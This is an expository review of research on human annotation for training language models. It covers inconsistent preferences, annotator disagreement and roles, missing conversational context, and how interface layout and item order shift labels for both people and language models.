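### Whether inconsistency means there is no preference

Both versions of the model assume that a true value lies behind the noise. In *Position*, a paper about training on human preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on research into opinion surveys to argue that there may be none. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave only weakly related answers. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a "non-attitude". Psychologists have since shown that people also construct preferences as they answer, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate".

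Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for cases where the same person's ratings were inconsistent across similar prompts. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

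Neither figure reliably measures instability. The PluriHarms ratings cover only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful in four of them, so a gap of 15 points could be correct. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the comparisons differed by more than 30 points. The PRISM figures are inconsistent. The paper gives an average gap of 23.7 points across all pairs, but if 80% of the gaps were below 15, the rest would have to average nearly 60.

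In 44 cases in the PRISM dataset, the same person gave clearly different scores to the same model's answer to the same prompt. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes (the person had no real opinion), 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled view.

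The researchers labelled a case a non-attitude largely when they could think of no plausible reason to prefer a higher or lower score, so the label can't show that a preference was absent. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges fell into this group, which follows almost directly from the rule. The matching also ignored the rest of the conversation. "How can I help you today?" may deserve a good score as an opening and a poor one after the user has explained the problem.

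Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. For 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Training data based on majority verdicts would therefore differ noticeably depending on whose answers counted.

This doesn't show that the excluded annotators had no preferences or that the new verdicts were better. Strict annotators may look consistent simply because scores that all fall between 90 and 100 can never differ by 15 points. Filtering by consistency would then select strict people. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

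Annotators can have a real preference and still answer inconsistently, for several reasons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to maximise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the gap to surface wording, but the annotator may have opposed sabotage throughout and mistaken the second request for ordinary engineering. Inattention is another possible cause, though Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Question order can also shift answers.

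Weak preferences are especially easy to mistake for no preference. Someone who prefers answer A to answer B 75% of the time has a real leaning, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. But if that person compares the two answers twice, the choices will match only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), compared with 50% for someone who chooses at random. A few repeated items can't reliably distinguish the two people.

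Consistent ratings don't prove a preference either. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand answer will be consistent whenever the same answers appear in the same positions. Another may consistently read "helpful" as "informative" when the project meant "practical". The repeated ratings support a narrower conclusion than the paper's: one score is weak evidence of what a person thinks, particularly about an exchange as slight as a greeting.

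### The case for keeping disagreement

Other researchers worry about the opposite error, treating real differences as noise and deleting them. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Both years can be acceptable answers, but training on only the more popular one would teach a model to reject the other.

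In one study, 20 Malaysians judged chatbot answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who could accept as many answers as they liked and gave a reason for each decision. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more judges. On how to show solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three judges accepted an answer that gave pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. For 44 prompts, answers tied for the most support, so picking a single best answer would have required a tie-breaking rule.

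The 79% figure is weaker evidence of hidden consensus than it looks, because it mostly reflects how readily the judges accepted answers. They accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Under a stricter test, 21.5% of the prompts had at least two answers that all three judges accepted, compared with about 18% expected from random acceptance.

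In 225 of 321 individual judgements (70%), one person accepted more than one answer to the same prompt, often with a specific reason. A form that allowed only one choice would have hidden this. Such a form is still useful for recording which acceptable answer people prefer, but its results don't show that the other answer is unacceptable.

Annotators might also disagree because they have too little information. To test this, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026) had five annotators judge whether each of 225 statements followed from a written description of a photograph, contradicted it or did neither. The same annotators later judged each statement against the photograph itself. They explained each judgment and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 6.

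The photographs did not clearly reduce disagreement overall. Disagreement fell for 63 statements and rose for 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. A photograph can resolve questions that a caption leaves open, but it also gives people more details to interpret differently. The result may not apply to other material, because Riedler and colleagues chose only statements that an earlier dataset had labelled "neutral", meaning the caption neither supported nor contradicted them.

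Annotators were also fairly confident when they disagreed. On descriptions that split them three to two, their average confidence was 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 on unanimous ones. This is evidence that they weren't guessing, although confident people can be wrong. In 391 cases, an annotator kept the same label for the photograph and gave a clear explanation, and in 157 of these (40%) the reason changed. Some change is natural when the evidence changes, but it means that people can choose the same label for different reasons.

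Both studies support keeping each annotator's label, and preferably a reason for it, until someone has worked out why the annotators differ, though neither shows that every minority label is valid. Chew and colleagues recommend clarifying the instructions or the items if the differences come mainly from the items. If the differences come mainly from the annotators, they recommend collecting more information about those people and training on the spread of their labels.

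### How the annotator's role defines an error

Whether a stable difference of opinion is an error depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical paper on training with human feedback. Annotators may extend the designers' judgements to cases the designers have no time to examine. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, so that their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree.

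Suppose annotators must decide whether a chatbot may quote an offensive word from a popular song, and 30% say no. If they are extending the company's policy and the policy allows the quotation, the 30% are wrong. If they are providing evidence of public opinion, the 30% is itself the finding. If they are a panel with authority, the minority has lost a vote but hasn't made an error. The roles lead to different standards for a single label:

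| Role | A label is wrong if... | Suitable annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | the designers would have chosen differently | People who can reproduce the designers' choices |
| Evidence about facts | the facts contradict it | People with relevant knowledge |
| Evidence about a community's views | it misreports those views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well |
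| Authority | it doesn't record what the annotator decided | A random, representative panel |

In the earlier equation, a personal reading (δ) is an error when annotators extend the designers' judgement, but it is information when they speak for a community. How much non-attitudes matter also depends on the role. A survey of public values is useless if the public has no view on the question, but an annotator can apply a company's tone policy without having an opinion about tone.

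The annotators' role also determines which quality checks make sense. If they are applying the designers' judgement to more items, their labels can be checked against gold items, which the designers have labelled themselves. If they represent a population, Coyne advises against both gold items and agreement measures, because both penalise the differences the project is meant to record. These annotators can still click the wrong button, and having them label the same items again can catch some of those slips without holding them to anyone else's answer.

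Coyne finds that two AI developers gave annotators different roles in their early work. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT was "aligning to our preferences", and they screened annotators for agreement with their own labels. In a paper that year, Anthropic's researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne interprets Anthropic's approach as treating annotators as sources of evidence.

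The OpenAI and Anthropic projects both mixed annotator roles to some extent. OpenAI told annotators to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not make clear whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain low agreement, because annotators may in effect be answering different questions. Anthropic kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which could make the crowd workers' judgements less independent.

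Mixed roles can also mislead the public. If a company removes annotators who disagree with its staff and then presents the results as the public's values, it appears to share responsibility for decisions it largely made itself. A panel has real authority only if it is representative and the company agrees to be bound by its judgments. Coyne notes that companies seldom explicitly agree to this.

Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each quality that a project labels. Designers can decide a chatbot's tone, people with relevant knowledge can check a medicine's dose, and a representative sample can report what a community finds offensive. For politically contested questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a side, Coyne favours a panel with authority. Separate roles would require several labelling processes where many projects have one, and someone would still have to decide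 how much weight to give each quality. The argument is also untested, and Coyne calls for experiments on whether instructions written for different roles change people's labels.

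## Missing context and how much of it to show

An annotator who understands the guidelines can still choose the wrong label if the screen leaves out something the label depends on. Showing more context can help, but a long history takes time to read, and annotators may skip it. Sometimes they agree with each other less after reading it.

### How context goes missing

Suppose the software company's annotators see only a customer's last message, which reads, "Yes, all of them. Thanks a lot." They have to guess whether the customer is complaining. The thanks are sarcastic if a support agent had just asked whether the update deleted any photos, but sincere if the agent had restored the photos and asked whether they were all there.

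Dataset makers often remove context when they take single messages out of conversations or sample a few turns at random. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) listed ten public datasets of offensive comments, and annotators had no context in seven of them. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) deliberately shortened tutoring conversations to five turns because people comparing longer ones kept going back and forth between them. Some conversations were then too short to judge, so annotators could answer "Both are Equal", which could mean either that the tutors were equally good or that there was too little to go on.

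Other context was never in the text. In *Do we need to answer that question?* (2026), annotators gave varying judgements of how essential a question was to a conversation. The paper explains that such judgements can depend on the speakers' surroundings and prior knowledge, which a transcript does not record.

### How often earlier messages change a label

Pavlopoulos and colleagues had two groups judge whether 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone away. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The label differed for 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were judged toxic only with context and four only without it. For example, "Great argument!" looks like praise until the reader sees that the previous comment called someone stupid. Since the two groups were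 made up of different people, some of the 13 differences may be ordinary disagreement.

Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, found a larger effect, mostly in the opposite direction. Crowd workers labelled 8,018 tweets with the preceding thread, and about three months later workers from the same pool labelled them without it. Workers labelled 18% of the tweets abusive without the thread and 10% with it. Much of the difference came from swearing, which the thread often showed to be joking between friends. The correlation between swearing and the label "abusive" fell from 0.77 to 0.39 when annotators could see the thread.

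Menini and colleagues also report that annotators who saw the thread labelled fewer tweets abusive when it was longer (12% after one earlier tweet, but 6% after six or more). Seeing the thread doesn't explain all of this gap, because annotators who didn't see it also labelled fewer tweets abusive in the longer threads (14%, compared with 20%). But seeing the thread reduced the number of abusive labels more when it was long, by 56% after six or more earlier tweets compared with 42% after one.

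More recent work confirms that the effect of context varies. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected toxicity ratings of posts about eight social groups, both from members of the group each post was about and from other people. Adding surrounding comments tended to shift labels towards "toxic" for posts about Muslims, Black people and women, and away from it for posts about the other five groups. Disagreement between members and non-members fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for the other six groups. These shifts depend partly on the added comments, which a language model wrote in a harmful and a benign version for each post.

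### No history, some history or all of it

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested how the amount of conversation history affects annotators. They took 40 conversations in which a user asks for film recommendations and chose one of the recommender's replies from each. Annotators judged whether the reply was relevant, meaning that the film fit the request, and rated its usefulness on a three-point scale. They saw zero, three or seven earlier messages, with seven treated as the full history. When rating usefulness, they also saw the user's next message. Three people judged each reply on each question, and 78 crowd workers took part in this experiment and a follow-up.

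Annotators agreed more on relevance when they saw more of the conversation history. Cohen's kappa was 0.53 with no earlier messages, 0.61 with three and 0.70 with all of them. For usefulness, kappa rose from 0.64 with no earlier messages to 0.68 with three, then fell to 0.56 with all of them.

Annotators who saw no history also rated more replies relevant and useful. Siro and colleagues call this a positivity bias and attribute it to a lack of evidence against the reply. If a user writes "Anything else like that?" and the system recommends a horror film, an annotator who can't see that the user wanted a family comedy has no reason to object. Developers who tested a system this way would overestimate its quality.

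Showing annotators more of the conversation history can lower their agreement when the history conflicts with other evidence. Suppose the system recommends a film that the user has already mentioned seeing, and the user replies, "I'll watch it tonight." The recommendation looks like a success without the history, but annotators who see the earlier statement may disagree about whether to go by it or by the reply. Siro and colleagues found conflicts of this kind in their data. A rule about which evidence takes priority might restore agreement, though they did not test one.

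The fall in kappa from 0.68 to 0.56 could also be due to chance. With two annotators and 40 items, a kappa near 0.6 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.2, and averaging over three annotators narrows that only somewhat. Siro and colleagues tested whether each kappa was above the chance level, but not whether the kappas differed from one another.

The labels themselves changed a great deal. Relevance labels given without history matched those given with the full history only 61% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Usefulness labels matched 15% of the time, below the one third expected by chance with three options. Annotators within each condition agreed moderately well, but the labels differed so much between conditions that many in at least one condition must be wrong. Agreement between annotators can't show which condition that is, and the researchers had no ratings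 from the people who had asked for the films. For relevance, there is still good reason to trust the labels given with the full history, since it is the most likely to include the user's request.

### A first request or a summary in place of the history

In the follow-up, annotators judged the same replies but saw one of three short substitutes for the earlier messages. The first was the user's first request, which a program found by searching the opening messages for phrases such as "looking for" and "recommend me". The second was a sentence by the language model GPT-4 stating what the user wanted. The third was a GPT-4 summary of the conversation, meant to be less than half as long as the original.

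| What annotators saw besides the reply | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Full history | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| User's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Model-written statement of the request | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Model-written summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The simplest substitute produced the highest agreement on both questions. The summary slightly improved agreement on relevance but not on usefulness, and the model-written statement did no better than showing nothing. These differences have the same wide margins of error as before. Siro and colleagues say that GPT-4 sometimes misrepresented the order of events or the user's way of speaking. They had already replaced 15 summaries that left out more than a third of the films. Annotators also complained that the summaries didn't convey the user's emotions.

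The first request probably worked well because users in this dataset tend to want the same thing throughout. If a user asked for a comedy and then changed their mind, every annotator would judge the reply by the same outdated request. Siro and colleagues warn that the labels annotators agreed on in this condition may not always have been the most accurate. They recommend model-written context for conversations in which preferences change, but did not test it on any such conversations.

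They also report that the substitutes took less time than the full history, but give no times. The saving may have been small, since these conversations averaged about 150 words.

Some newer projects combine a shortened history with original text. *CIG* (2026), which measures how much each contribution adds to a debate, showed annotators the three preceding contributions in full and a summary of the earlier discussion. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), annotators checked each claim against a conversation in which software had highlighted the quarter of the sentences most similar to the claim. Highlighting can miss a sentence that contradicts the claim in different words, but the annotator can still find that sentence in the conversation, which would be impossible if a summary had omitted it.

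### When the missing context is expertise

Annotators can see a whole message and still lack the knowledge to interpret it. *Closing the Knowledge Gap in Designing Data Annotation Interfaces* (Ara, Salemi and colleagues, 2024) studied this with tweets about Hurricane Ian. Volunteers and disaster-management experts decided whether tweets concerned means of transport or damaged infrastructure that mattered to emergency services.

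The volunteers and experts disagreed on 909 tweets. A specialist with decades of experience reviewed them and sided with the expert in 51% of cases, with the volunteer in 43%, and with neither in 6%. Disagreement with an expert was therefore poor evidence that a volunteer was wrong.

Ara and colleagues traced the volunteers' mistakes mainly to misleading words and hidden context. A tweet that mentions a car may have nothing to do with the emergency, yet one volunteer estimated that they chose by keyword about 70% of the time. A tweet with no obvious keyword may still matter to someone who knows, for example, when a transport agency has to send a crew to clear a road. Participants also missed the pictures and links that the text-only display left out.

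The researchers built an interface called Context with a hint for each cause. To find misleading words, a program counts how often each word appears in relevant and irrelevant tweets among those that people had disagreed about:

score = the larger of the two counts / the total count

The program scores each word by the share of its occurrences that fall in the kind of tweet, relevant or irrelevant, where it appears more often. If "bridge" appeared 12 times in relevant tweets and 8 times in irrelevant ones, its score would be 12/20 = 0.6. A score of 1 means that a word appears in only one kind of tweet, and 0.5 means an even split. The program treats words as ambiguous if they score 0.7 or less and occur at least three times in each kind, and it shows the annotator the most ambiguous ones. For the hidden context, a language model writes an explanation based on the label's definition and the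 reasons earlier annotators gave for their conflicting choices.

Thirteen new volunteers compared Context with two other designs, Highlight and Reasoning. The Highlight design coloured words typical of relevant or irrelevant tweets, and the Reasoning design showed arguments written by a model for and against a label. Each volunteer labelled 40 tweets with each design and then rated the design from 1 to 7.

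| | Highlight | Reasoning | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels correct | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Minutes for 40 tweets | 16.6 | 25.2 | 23.1 |
| Rating: helps me label accurately | 3.08 | 3.77 | 4.54 |
| Rating: helps me label quickly | 3.54 | 3.15 | 4.69 |
| Rating: shows me what I could overlook | 3.23 | 4.31 | 5.54 |

The volunteers liked Context best, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. They also rated it the quickest, although they took 39% longer with it than with Highlight.

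Accuracy was low partly because the test used only tweets that earlier volunteers had mislabelled. Half the correct answers were "yes" and half "no", so guessing would have scored 0.50. The trial had no plain screen for comparison, so it can't show whether any of the three designs helped. With only 13 people, it could also have missed a modest improvement. But Context's explanations drew on earlier disagreements about the same tweets used in the test, an advantage it would lack in ordinary use. It still did not beat simple highlighting, which is a reason to doubt its value.

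### Clips in order or at random

The order in which annotators see or hear items can also give them context. For *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) recorded 28 people answering personal questions, such as what they felt most grateful for, and cut the answers into clips of about 12 seconds. Crowd workers rated how excited and how positive the speaker sounded in each of 2,574 clips. Some workers heard the clips of an answer in their original order, while others heard clips from different speakers in random order. Neither group could go back and change a rating. Eight workers rated each clip in each condition.

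Workers agreed more closely when they rated the clips in random order. For excitement, the spread of ratings for the same clip was 1.55 points in random order and 1.62 in the original order. For positivity, it was 1.07 and 1.14. Yet the ratings given in the original order were closer to the speakers' reports of their own emotions. The improvement was statistically significant but small. The gap between workers' ratings and speakers' reports was about 1.1 to 2 points, and the original order reduced it by 0.06 to 0.15 points.

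If the goal is to label what speakers felt, this favours playing clips in their original order. However, speakers rated each answer as a whole, not each clip, so workers who heard an answer from the beginning may have come closer to the speakers' ratings by rating its general mood. If the goal is to label what a listener can hear in a single clip, random order is better because earlier clips can't influence the rating.

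The right choice also depends on what the trained model will receive. Models that received one clip at a time predicted positivity with less error when annotators had labeled the clips in random order (1.13 points, compared with 1.20 for in-order labels). Jaiswal and colleagues tested each model against the kind of labels it was trained on, so the lower error shows that random-order labels were easier to predict, not that they were more accurate. When the models also received the four preceding clips, error in predicting excitement fell by 10.5% with in-order labels but by only 4.4% with random-order ones. A model that will receive the preceding clips in use should therefore be trained on labels from annotators who had them too.

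### Long conversations and agent transcripts

Annotators now also judge transcripts of AI agents, which can be far longer than a chat. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching the web or running a program, and its transcript records each one. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 graduate students read transcripts of failed tasks, averaging 156 steps each, to identify the step that introduced the decisive error and the part of the system responsible. A transcript typically took 30 to 40 minutes.

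In one travel-planning task, an agent at step 73 recorded nightly hotel prices as two-night totals. A later check corrected a different budget mistake but kept the wrong hotel price. An annotator who saw only the end of the transcript might notice the wrong total but could not tell where the error came from.

Even with the complete transcript, pairs of annotators blamed the same part of the system only 66.1% of the time and chose the same step 40.3% of the time. Most disagreements about the step were large, with 38.1% of all pairs choosing steps more than 20 apart. The median gap was zero steps when two annotators blamed the same part and 42 when they blamed different parts. Annotators also had summaries from a language model to help them navigate, but had to support every label with evidence from the original transcript, so a summary could save time without replacing the evidence. Two experts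 settled the disagreements, and the project excluded 60 of 1,200 transcripts, some because the cause remained ambiguous.

Annotators agree much more when they answer simpler questions about long transcripts. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators judged whether an agent had completed its task, and kappa ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 for more detailed labels, but both annotators started from the same draft by a language model, which may have made their answers more similar.

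The effort of reading and labelling also limits what projects collect. Participants in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, had to make several judgements for every turn, and only 38 of its 200 conversations ran past six turns. Annotators for *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) rated the coherence of conversations too long to read in full, so they read the first 25 turns and then different parts of the rest. They could easily miss a contradiction between two distant passages this way.

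Annotators may also ignore context that is on the screen. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed more of the preceding comments in early trials, workers tended to disregard all of them. The researchers therefore asked workers whether the previous comment was more, less or equally toxic, which required them to read it. The interface in *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) makes workers label each turn before they can rate the whole conversation. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators see a comment in its original thread and mark the words in or around it that indicate whom it targets and what it implies.

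*DialFork* (2026), which tests whether chatbots follow set procedures, gave most annotators conversations from a single task so that they had to learn only one workflow. This gives annotators background knowledge without adding to their reading for each item, but anyone who misunderstands the workflow may repeat the mistake in every conversation.

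## How screen layout and question order change labels

Annotators can label the same message differently, even with the same context and guidelines, when the screen asks for the label in a different way. Suppose the software company wants to know whether each message is a complaint and whether it is rude. It could put two tick boxes on one screen, ask the questions on separate screens, or have annotators check every message for complaints before checking any for rudeness. In experiments, choices like these have changed the share of messages given a label by several percentage points.

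### What survey researchers already knew

People answer a survey question in four stages, as Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter explain in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2026), a course on applying survey methods to labelling. They understand the question, retrieve the relevant information, form a judgement and choose a response. They can skip any stage or make a mistake in it.

Small changes in a question can change the answer. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking whether a government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television instead of whether it should "allow" them. Many people also settle for a good enough answer to save the effort of weighing every option. With a list of tick boxes, they may tick the first one that fits and move on. Some give incorrect answers to shorten the survey.

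Earlier questions also affect answers to later ones. A judgement may move towards the previous item (assimilation) or away from it (contrast), and answers tend to get worse as people tire. Answers to opinion questions depend more on the form of the question than answers to factual ones do. Labelling may be more vulnerable to these effects than an ordinary survey because annotators answer the same question over and over.

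### Five screens for the same tweets

Kern and colleagues tested whether these effects carry over to labelling. They recruited 917 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of five screen designs. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then labelled up to 50 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. In every design, the researchers collected three hate speech labels and three offensive language labels for each of 3,000 tweets.

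| Design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen: tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Two rounds through all tweets, hate speech first | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Two rounds through all tweets, offensive language first | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators used each label least often when both appeared on one screen. The share of tweets labeled as hate speech was highest in the two-round design that began with hate speech, where it was a quarter higher than in the one-screen design, although the tweets were identical.

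Order seems to matter too. With two rounds, annotators labelled 59.0% of tweets offensive when they answered that question first and 54.4% when they answered it second. The effect on hate speech with two screens was smaller (29.6% and 28.2%). Kern and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but it could be due to chance. If the share of tweets labelled as hate speech typically varies by 15 points between annotators, randomly assigning about 180 people to each design would by itself produce differences of around 1.6 points, but rarely gaps of five to seven points.

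The direction of these effects is hard to predict, so a project can't rely on a standard correction for its layout. In a similar experiment from 2022, which Kern and colleagues summarise, annotators labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive when both labels were on one screen, but 34% to 35% when each label had its own screen. In the larger study, putting both labels on one screen lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive.

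### Models trained on each set of labels

To test whether the differences in labels affected trained models, Kern and colleagues used each design's labels to train copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They trained on 2,250 tweets and tested on the other 750, keeping all three labels per tweet instead of reducing them to a majority label. They repeated the training ten times with different random settings and averaged the results.

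The main measure was balanced accuracy. For offensive language, this is the average of the share of "offensive" labels the model matches and the share of "not offensive" labels it matches. Random guessing scores 50%. The table gives results on a test set that combines labels from all five designs.

| Design that supplied the training labels | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 77.2% | 69.0% |
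| Two screens, hate speech first | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens, offensive language first | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Two rounds, hate speech first | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| Two rounds, offensive language first | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The choice of screen made a difference of up to 3 points for offensive language and 2.3 for hate speech. Models also needed more examples to reach an acceptable score on hate speech when their labels came from the two-round design that left hate speech until last.

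Kern and colleagues found that models did not score higher when their training and test labels came from the same screen design, even though both sets would share that design's peculiarities. Scores depended more on which design had supplied the test labels. When those came from the one-screen design, models scored below average on offensive language but higher on hate speech than with test labels from any other design. A developer could therefore raise or lower a model's score by changing only the screen on which people label the test set.

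The trained models' predictions also agreed across designs more than the labels did. For hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha between designs was 0.48 to 0.60 for the majority labels and 0.75 to 0.84 for the models' predictions. Training seems to have removed much of the difference between designs. Some of that difference probably did not come from the screens, because two groups using the same screen would also disagree when each tweet has only three labels. The experiment did not assign a second group to any screen, so it could not measure that disagreement.

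### Why the experiment can't identify the most accurate screen

The tweets had no independent set of correct labels. People dispute what counts as hate speech, and Kern and colleagues saw no reason to trust earlier annotators' labels more than their own. They could therefore test the models only against labels from the same five designs. Four of those designs asked about the two labels separately, so the combined test set may have put the model trained on one-screen labels at a disadvantage, even if those labels were the best.

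The causes are also uncertain. On the single screen, annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, particularly as a list of tick boxes doesn't force an answer about each label. This could explain why they ticked "offensive" less often, but it explains the low share of hate speech less well, because that box came first. Seeing both labels together may also have made annotators focus on the difference between them. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they defined offensive language as falling short of hate speech but then said that some tweets contained both. Kern and colleagues acknowledge that they should have included a sixth design with the order of the boxes reversed.

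In the 2026 course, Eckman and colleagues call the one-screen design "not ideal". The original experiment, which Eckman and Kreuter both worked on, concluded more cautiously that no design was clearly superior. It recommended using several designs within a project. This would stop one screen from shaping the whole dataset and let the developers measure how much their labels depend on the screen, though it wouldn't make any single label more accurate.

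### The order of the items

Annotators' standards can also shift during a task. Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), summarises two studies of this. In the first, annotators judged a tweet less hateful when it followed a more hateful one, which is initial evidence of a contrast effect. In the second, annotators became less likely to label tweets hateful or offensive as the task went on, though the decline was small, if statistically significant.

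Beck mentions both tiredness and learning as possible reasons for such a drift. If annotators get tired, their last labels are the least reliable, but if they gradually learn what the labels mean, their first ones are. A project can't tell from the decline alone which happened, and would need gold items at the start and end of a session to find out.

Beck recommends showing items in random order, as do Eckman and colleagues, and the course specifies a different order for each annotator. Random order doesn't prevent the drift, but without it the same items would come last for every annotator and be less likely to be labeled hateful. Random order suits parts of a conversation less well than items that stand alone. In the emotion study described earlier, hearing clips in their original order brought ratings slightly closer to the speakers' own.

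Random order also conflicts with active learning, in which a program chooses the items whose labels would help the model most. Active learning reduces the number of labels a project has to buy, but annotators no longer see items in random order. Beck advises weighing the savings against the expected bias. One possible compromise is to let the program choose a batch and then shuffle it separately for each annotator.

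### The same test on language models

Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the problem. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral label the same 3,000 tweets. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each of 12 designs, which varied whether the model gave the two labels together (in either order) or separately, whether it received tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it also had to state its confidence.

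The models were consistent when the design stayed the same, with a median kappa of 0.91 between repeated runs. When only the design changed, median kappa fell to 0.76. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and design. Much of that range came from the choice of model, since GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6% and the older GPT-4o-mini averaged 39.8%.

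To compare models with people, Reiter and colleagues used only the six designs that didn't ask for confidence, because the human annotators had never had to state theirs. The figures are standard deviations, which measure how far the share of tweets with each label typically varied between designs:

| | People (five designs) | Language models (six designs) |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.3 points | 4.6 points |
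| Hate speech | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

The comparison is rough because people and models had different sets of designs. But design clearly affected the models' labels too, and not in the same way as people's. Putting both labels on one screen lowered the share that people labelled offensive by about 6 points, while asking models for both labels at once raised it by 2.7. Those prompts put offensive language first, whereas the human screen listed hate speech first. With hate speech first, the models' share rose by only 1.1 points, which is a smaller contrast but still in the opposite direction from people. Testing a screen on people therefore can't show how a model will respond to the equivalent prompt.

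Asking a model how sure it was changed its labels, so this doesn't solve the problem either. The request raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share labeled hate speech by 1 point.

### A basic and an advanced interface

*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested two interfaces for labelling scientific abstracts and, unlike the tweet studies, had expert labels to check the results against. The study split 200 abstracts into 3,177 segments, and crowd workers labelled each one as background, purpose, method, finding or other. One group used a basic interface that a researcher with no experience of designing such tasks had deliberately kept simple. Another used an advanced interface with visual feedback on each click, a colour-coded overview of the labels so far and a time lock to prevent hasty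 submissions. Each segment received 20 labels through each interface, for a total of 127,080.

Which interface looks better depends on how the labels are combined. The researchers tried eight methods, including majority vote and two that estimate each worker's reliability, one-coin Dawid-Skene and MACE. One-coin Dawid-Skene, a simpler version of the Dawid and Skene method, gives each worker a single accuracy score. MACE estimates how likely each worker is to be answering without regard to the item. The researchers also removed poor workers after each batch and tested the effect of discarding all their labels.

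| Labels used and method | Basic | Advanced | Advanced plus GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers, majority vote | 47.7% | 44.2% | 51.7% |
| All workers, one-coin Dawid-Skene | 66.3% | 51.7% | 87.3% |
| All workers, MACE | 67.5% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Poor workers excluded, majority vote | 52.2% | 49.0% | 58.3% |
| Poor workers excluded, one-coin Dawid-Skene | 67.1% | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| Poor workers excluded, MACE | 67.5% | 80.7% | 87.0% |

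With majority vote, the basic interface scored about 3 points higher, but the best result for the advanced interface was 14 points above the best for the basic one. Most workers were right only 20% to 30% of the time, not much better than picking one of five labels at random, so results depended heavily on whether a method could identify the careful minority. He and colleagues found labels from the advanced interface were more consistent, which probably made the careful workers easier to identify.

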